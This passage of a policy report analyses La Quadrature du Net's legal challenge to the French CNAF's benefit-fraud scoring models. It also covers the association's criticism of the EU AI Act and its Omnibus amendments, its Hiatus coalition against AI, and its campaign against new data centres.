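The coalition's alternative claim is direct discrimination, meaning that the formula itself uses protected characteristics to raise scores. The coalition argues that variables about separation and children targeted single parents, and therefore women, who head about 93% of the single-parent households that receive benefits.

When the coalition made this argument, it had only the 2014 variables. On 28 January 2026 it asked for the 2018 model's variables, and two days later it had received no reply. The CNAF's table for the 2018 model supports the coalition's argument. The odds ratio was 1.7 for single parents compared with people in couples with children, and 1.6 for people with a non-EU nationality compared with French people. The table gives less support to the association's statement that disability benefits raise the score, since the odds ratio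 was 0.5 for most recipients of the adult disability allowance.

The CNAF defends the use of family circumstances by saying it needs this information to calculate benefits. The coalition replies, convincingly, that a CAF has to know how many adults live in a household to pay it correctly, but that this doesn't by itself justify using the information to decide whom to investigate.

The 2026 model is easier to defend. The CNAF excluded sex, nationality and address from the start, and the statistical selection later removed disability benefits. The CNAF kept some family information where the benefit rules gave a reason. For instance, payments for children stop at certain ages, and parents may forget to declare an older child's earnings. The CNAF concedes that the model still takes account of people's economic situation, but considers this unavoidable because many benefits are means-tested.

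The coalition says that the new model still discriminates directly, through variables such as having a partner without work or receiving RSA. Some of its examples are weak. It considers an odds ratio of 1.9 linked to maintenance payments to be discrimination based on family situation. But the ratio is the same for people who declare that they receive maintenance and people who declare that they don't, and together these groups make up 55% of the sample. The variable seems to distinguish people who file quarterly income declarations from those who don't, rather than separated parents from everyone else.

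However, removing a variable doesn't necessarily remove its effect. Single parents often receive several means-tested benefits, which still raise the score. According to the coalition, the CNAF's study found nearly all the same groups over-represented among the new model's highest scores. The CNAF knew of the problem before it introduced the model. Minutes it published (CNAF, 2025) show that in November 2025 a working group of its ethics committee discussed discriminatory bias using single-parent families as its example. The CNAF has promised to monitor who is checked in practice and to make corrections if necessary.

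### Where the case stands

Ten more organisations, including the CGT trade union and the European network EDRi, filed a submission in support of the case in November 2025. The coalition announced them in January 2026, which brought it to 25 organisations. On 15 January the CNAF published the code of its new model. Five days later, according to the coalition, the CNAF was still arguing in court that its code should remain secret.

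The new model complicates the case because the coalition is challenging a refusal from 2024. The coalition has therefore asked the Conseil d'État, if it rejects the main claims, to end the scoring from 1 January 2026 because of the new model. It also wants the court to refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice, whose answer would apply across the Union.

The written phase was due to close at the end of January 2026, and the coalition expected a hearing that spring. Its brief of 30 January is the last known step. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign of a hearing, a ruling or a referral to the EU court.

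La Quadrature du Net has also criticised the scoring of people by France Travail, the unemployment agency, and by the health insurance system. Its latest case, brought in November 2026, challenges the agreements that govern the exchange of information between such bodies and the police, and the legislation behind those agreements. Local anti-fraud committees bring these bodies and the police together with the CAFs, and La Quadrature du Net (2026) says that police requests lead to several thousand CAF checks a year. A former inspector told the association that colleagues would also ask police contacts what their files contained about a person, or who owned the cars parked outside a claimant's home.

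## The AI Act and the association's case against AI

The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, bans some uses of AI and sets duties for others according to their risk. La Quadrature du Net thinks this approach mainly helps AI spread, including systems the association wants to end, such as AVS and the scoring of benefit recipients. It has also widened its criticism from particular systems to the AI industry as a whole.

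### The parts of the Act in dispute

Article 5 of the Act lists the banned practices. Annex III lists uses that are legal but high-risk, for example in policing, employment, education and welfare. Suppliers of high-risk systems must deal with foreseeable risks, control the quality of their data and keep records.

The most important ban for the police covers real-time remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition in a public place. They may still use it to look for missing people and victims of kidnapping, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to someone's life, and to find suspects in serious crimes such as murder. A country that wants to use these exceptions must pass a law, and a judge or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. The ban doesn't cover identifying people later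 from recordings.

Companies assess most of the systems in Annex III themselves. They first decide whether a system is high-risk. Under Article 6(3), a system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares work for a human. If the system is high-risk, the company checks whether it meets the requirements. Only certain biometric systems in Annex III need a certificate from an outside body.

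### The association's criticism in 2024

La Quadrature du Net's *With the AI Act adopted, the techno-solutionist gold-rush can continue* (2024) appeared the day after the member states adopted the Act. The association had hoped that the EU would at least ban facial recognition, as more than 250,000 people had asked through the Reclaim Your Face campaign. But it found that every police technology it opposed seemed to remain legal, from AVS to software that predicts where crime will occur. It called the exceptions for live facial recognition "feet in the door" and said governments would probably widen them. It also objected that police and immigration services can keep their high-risk systems out of the public register, and that the Act exempts the military and national security.

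The criticism of the police rules is the strongest part of the association's case. AVS that only detects events doesn't identify anyone, so the ban on biometric identification doesn't cover it. The fear about exceptions is also reasonable, since France has already extended and widened its AVS experiment.

The association is less convincing on self-assessment, where it wrote that companies could escape all the rules by declaring their systems harmless. A system in Annex III that profiles people is always high-risk, whatever its supplier thinks, and this should cover a benefit score. Companies that use the Article 6(3) exemption must also register the system in an EU database. Still, a company has an obvious interest in deciding that its own product needs no further checks.

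The association has taken two positions on social scoring. In 2024 it said that the CNAF's scoring remained legal because the Act only banned scores that combined data from different areas of life. In EDRi's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (January 2026), it wrote that social scoring algorithms fall under the Act's prohibitions. The Act bans scores that lead to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated context, and also scores that lead to unjustified or disproportionate treatment. The second rule is more promising for the association, because the CNAF mainly uses benefit data to check benefits. The association would still have to show that the checks were unjustified or disproportionate, which is close to what it is already arguing before the Conseil d'État.

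The Act's supporters describe it very differently. The European Parliament's press release on approving the text, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, presented it as a guarantee of fundamental rights and highlighted its limits on police biometrics and its ban on social scoring. In *AI Act*, Melchior, a negotiator for the liberal Renew group, argues that the Commission's original ban on biometric mass surveillance was full of loopholes and that Parliament opposed them. The association accepts that Parliament extended the bans, but says that national governments, especially France's, then undid most of the extensions.

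La Quadrature du Net accuses France of working to keep police facial recognition legal and of using digital sovereignty as an excuse to weaken the AI Act. It calls the excuse misleading because the government also welcomed a €4 billion investment by Microsoft, which had just announced a partnership with Mistral AI, the French company that the government promotes as its national champion. In February 2025, President Macron said that Europe would cut itself off from innovation if it regulated first. This is consistent with the association's accusations, but he said it after the EU had adopted the Act, and it does not establish what French negotiators had asked for.

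### What the AI Omnibus changed

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation known as the AI Omnibus. The main reason was that the technical standards companies needed to prove compliance were late, as the Sénat also noted. The law firm Cooley sets out the new timetable in Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*:

| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
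| Original bans in Article 5 | 2 February 2025 |
| New ban on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems for public authorities | 2 August 2030, at least for those already in use |

The last date matters most to the association, because many of the systems it opposes belong to public authorities. If the CNAF's score counts as high-risk, as the association believes, the CNAF may not have to meet the new requirements until 2030.

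The association warned in January 2026 that the reform could undermine the ban on social scoring. In the end, the EU kept the existing bans and added one. It also rejected a Commission proposal to drop the registration of systems that companies exempt under Article 6(3), but simplified the procedure.

Katia Roux of Amnesty International, who spoke alongside Le Querrec at the Assemblée nationale hearing of March 2026, criticized the delay itself. She pointed out that systems already on the market would escape the new duties, so suppliers had a reason to introduce theirs before the deadline. The final text keeps this exemption for systems whose design doesn't change significantly.

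Le Querrec focused on a second proposal, the Digital Omnibus on data. He argued that it would relieve large companies without simplifying much. He saw its narrower definition of personal data as a direct response to a 2024 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice against the targeted advertising industry. Pierrick Clément, a lawyer for the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, told the same hearing that two NGOs had traced several of the proposals to American technology companies. The proposal was still pending in November 2026. It could let companies train AI on personal data without asking people first, which the privacy group noyb called "digital expropriation", according to *L'Europe veut autoriser les IA à avaler vos données* (Erculisse, 2026).

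The association's warnings about the Omnibus are somewhat at odds with its earlier view that the Act would be "of no use" in stopping the spread of AI. If that view was right, delaying the Act would do little harm. Roux's position is easier to defend. She acknowledged that the EU's digital laws had gaps, but she considered those laws the best protection available and wanted the EU to enforce them strictly. Le Querrec also wanted strict enforcement of the GDPR.

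### What the association objects to in AI

In February 2025, just before an international AI summit in Paris, the association launched the Hiatus coalition. Its founding manifesto, *AI against human, social and environmental rights* (2025), had signatories from trade unions, environmental groups, the anti-globalisation movement Attac and L'Atelier Paysan, a farming organisation. Raquel Radaut signed as spokesperson for La Quadrature du Net. More than twenty organisations backed the coalition's op-ed in Le Monde, *L'intelligence artificielle accélère le désastre écologique, renforce les injustices* (2025).

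La Quadrature du Net's *Launch of the Hiatus Coalition, to Resist AI and its World* sets out the coalition's demands for democratic control of AI and a "drastic limitation of its uses". The coalition does not call for a total ban, and it accepts that certain applications might serve the general interest. During 2025 the association began to make the coalition more independent, so that coalition members could also work on subjects outside the association's priorities.

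The manifesto connects the association's older campaigns with a broader criticism of the economy. It argues that AI in public administration supports austerity by automating services while governments cut them, and that AI worsens discrimination by gender, class and race. *It's not AI, it's state-of-the-art exploitation*, La Quadrature du Net's appeal for donations for 2025, traces the power of the big technology companies to their years of data about people, the capital that this data attracted, and the chips, metals, water and electricity bought with that capital. It argues that each of these makes the companies harder to compete with or control.

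The association's concerns about work begin with what it sees as the exploitation of the hundreds of thousands of people, often in poor countries, who refine models and check their results. It also expects AI to give managers more control over staff, speed up work, lower wages and destroy skilled jobs. It accepts that some office workers save time with AI, but thinks employers will then expect more from them. The claim about data workers concerns the present, while much of the rest is prediction based on earlier waves of computerisation.

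La Quadrature du Net's latest subject is the effect of generative AI on the internet. Its *Comment l'IA noie INTERNET* (2026) avoids the term "AI" where it can, using "answer engine", "content generator" or "automated service" instead, so as not to make the technology seem magical or human. An answer engine shows a generated reply above the usual search results. Few people then click on the sources, which the company's system has chosen for them. The association calls this a wall between the user and the web, and considers it incompatible with the philosophy of net neutrality, its oldest cause.

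The comparison with net neutrality is only partly convincing, since that principle concerns the operators that carry traffic, and search engines have always ranked some pages above others. The association argues more convincingly that if fewer people visit websites, authors have less reason to write for human readers and more reason to write whatever a language model will pick up.

In its late 2026 appeal, La Quadrature du Net calls consumer generative AI a new layer of "pollution" and says it wants people to regain trust in what they read and see. It favours smaller, connected social networks that use fewer resources.

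Le Querrec gave a similar answer at the March hearing when the deputy Éric Bothorel asked whether the law should restrict what generative AI can produce. Bothorel cited Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. Its users had made about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including more than 23,000 involving minors. Le Querrec said the problem was that content is concentrated on a few very large platforms, and warned that checking content before publication could harm freedom of expression. But smaller networks alone would not stop an image generator from making such pictures. The ban that took effect in December 2026 addresses this more directly because it also covers suppliers whose systems foreseeably produce such images and lack adequate safeguards.

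The manifesto, the association's criticism of the AI Act and its donation appeals do not discuss catastrophic risk from advanced AI.

### The campaign against new data centres

The association's most practical campaign on AI concerned data centres. At the Paris summit, France announced €109 billion of private investment in AI, including €50 billion from the United Arab Emirates for a giant data centre, according to La Quadrature du Net's *AI Action Summit*. The association's main example of local harm is Marseille, where it says data centres delayed the electrification of the docks, so visiting cruise ships kept polluting a nearby district.

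The government wanted to speed up the construction of large data centres. Article 15 of a bill to simplify economic life would let them qualify as projects of "major national interest". La Quadrature du Net warned that the state could then rewrite local planning rules to suit a project, shorten public consultation and grant exemptions from environmental law, including species protection. Its *« Simplification » Bill* (2025) called on parliament to delete the article and impose a two-year moratorium. The association ran the campaign with the other members of Hiatus and with Le Nuage était sous nos pieds ("The cloud was under our feet"), a collective it had co-founded in 2024.

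The association also helped deputies prepare an amendment, published by the Assemblée nationale, that asked for a moratorium until a public debate had taken place on how to regulate data centres. Another amendment, *Amendement n° 1361* (Bouloux, 2025), would have deleted Article 15, but Bouloux withdrew it before the debate. Deputies also debated abolishing the "major national interest" status. The industry minister, Marc Ferracci, and the rapporteur, Stéphane Travert, opposed this, and Travert explained that they wanted to use the status to spread data centres across the country, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du mercredi 30 avril 2025* (2025).

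In February 2026 a Sénat committee rejected a separate bill to regulate where companies build data centres. It argued that French and European rules already largely covered planning, water use and waste heat, and that parliament should first finish work on measures such as Article 15. That argument is weak because the new status was partly meant to relax existing rules. The government has a better argument, which is that French electricity is mostly nuclear and therefore low-carbon, so emissions could rise if a moratorium moved a data centre to a country that burns more gas or coal. But this doesn't address residents' concerns about water or land, and the association also objects to the risks of nuclear power.

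Gossement (2026) explains in *Centres de données (data centers)* that Article 35 of the simplification law, which Parliament passed in May 2026, covers the authorisation of data centres.

### From harmful uses to a ban

The association bases its case for prohibition on what institutions use a system for. It sees the scoring of benefit recipients as a way to police the poor, and AVS as a way to control public space. It wants to end such systems rather than improve them, because a more accurate or less biased version would serve the same purpose. When the CNAF published the code of its new model in January 2026, for example, the association welcomed the publication but said that transparency was not enough.

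The starting point is sound for some harms. Perfectly accurate live facial recognition would make it easier for the police to follow anyone through a city. In benefit checks, however, much of the harm comes from errors and uneven selection, and a better model would spare some families a needless visit. The association's own lawsuit relies heavily on evidence of discrimination, which the CNAF could partly address by changing its model.

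Even when the harm lies in the use, a ban does not automatically follow, because the institution could change the use. The CNAF, for instance, could use much of the same data to look for people it has underpaid. To justify a ban, the association also has to show that the purpose is illegitimate, or that the harm is too great and no narrower rule would prevent it. This is difficult with benefit checks, whose aims even the rights ombudsman considered legitimate. It is easier with live facial recognition, because the same cameras can serve almost any purpose once they are in place.

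Another difficulty for the association's case is that people are biased too, and the CNAF has argued in court that no method of selection is neutral. An inspector's prejudices are harder to examine than a formula, and the association could criticise the old CNAF models in such detail only because they were written down. The association's best reply is that people could be selected for checks at random, though this would probably find fewer overpayments per check.

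At the March hearing, Clément offered an alternative to a general ban. He said he would personally consider all profiling bad, but European law requires each use of personal data to be legitimate, necessary and balanced. Audits can supply much of the evidence needed to judge this. The AI Omnibus allows companies to process sensitive data when strictly necessary to find and correct bias, and the CNAF's study of its own scores became the best evidence in the lawsuit against it. But an audit only reduces harm if someone acts on it, and the claimants say the disparities persist in the new model.

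The remaining objection is that prohibition would give up real benefits. Supporters of AI often cite software that detects cancer in medical images. The association replied in late 2024 that such tools were still in development and would only supplement doctors' knowledge, although some hospitals were already using them. Its main answer was that the example distracts from less attractive uses of AI, whether or not the tools work. It compared the example to a story that supporters of camera surveillance like to tell, in which facial recognition finds a lost little girl within minutes.

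This is a good reply to anyone who uses cancer detection to justify police surveillance. It is not a reason to give up cancer detection, and the association might not want to, since its manifesto allows for useful applications. But the manifesto contains no test for which applications are useful enough and does not specify who should decide.
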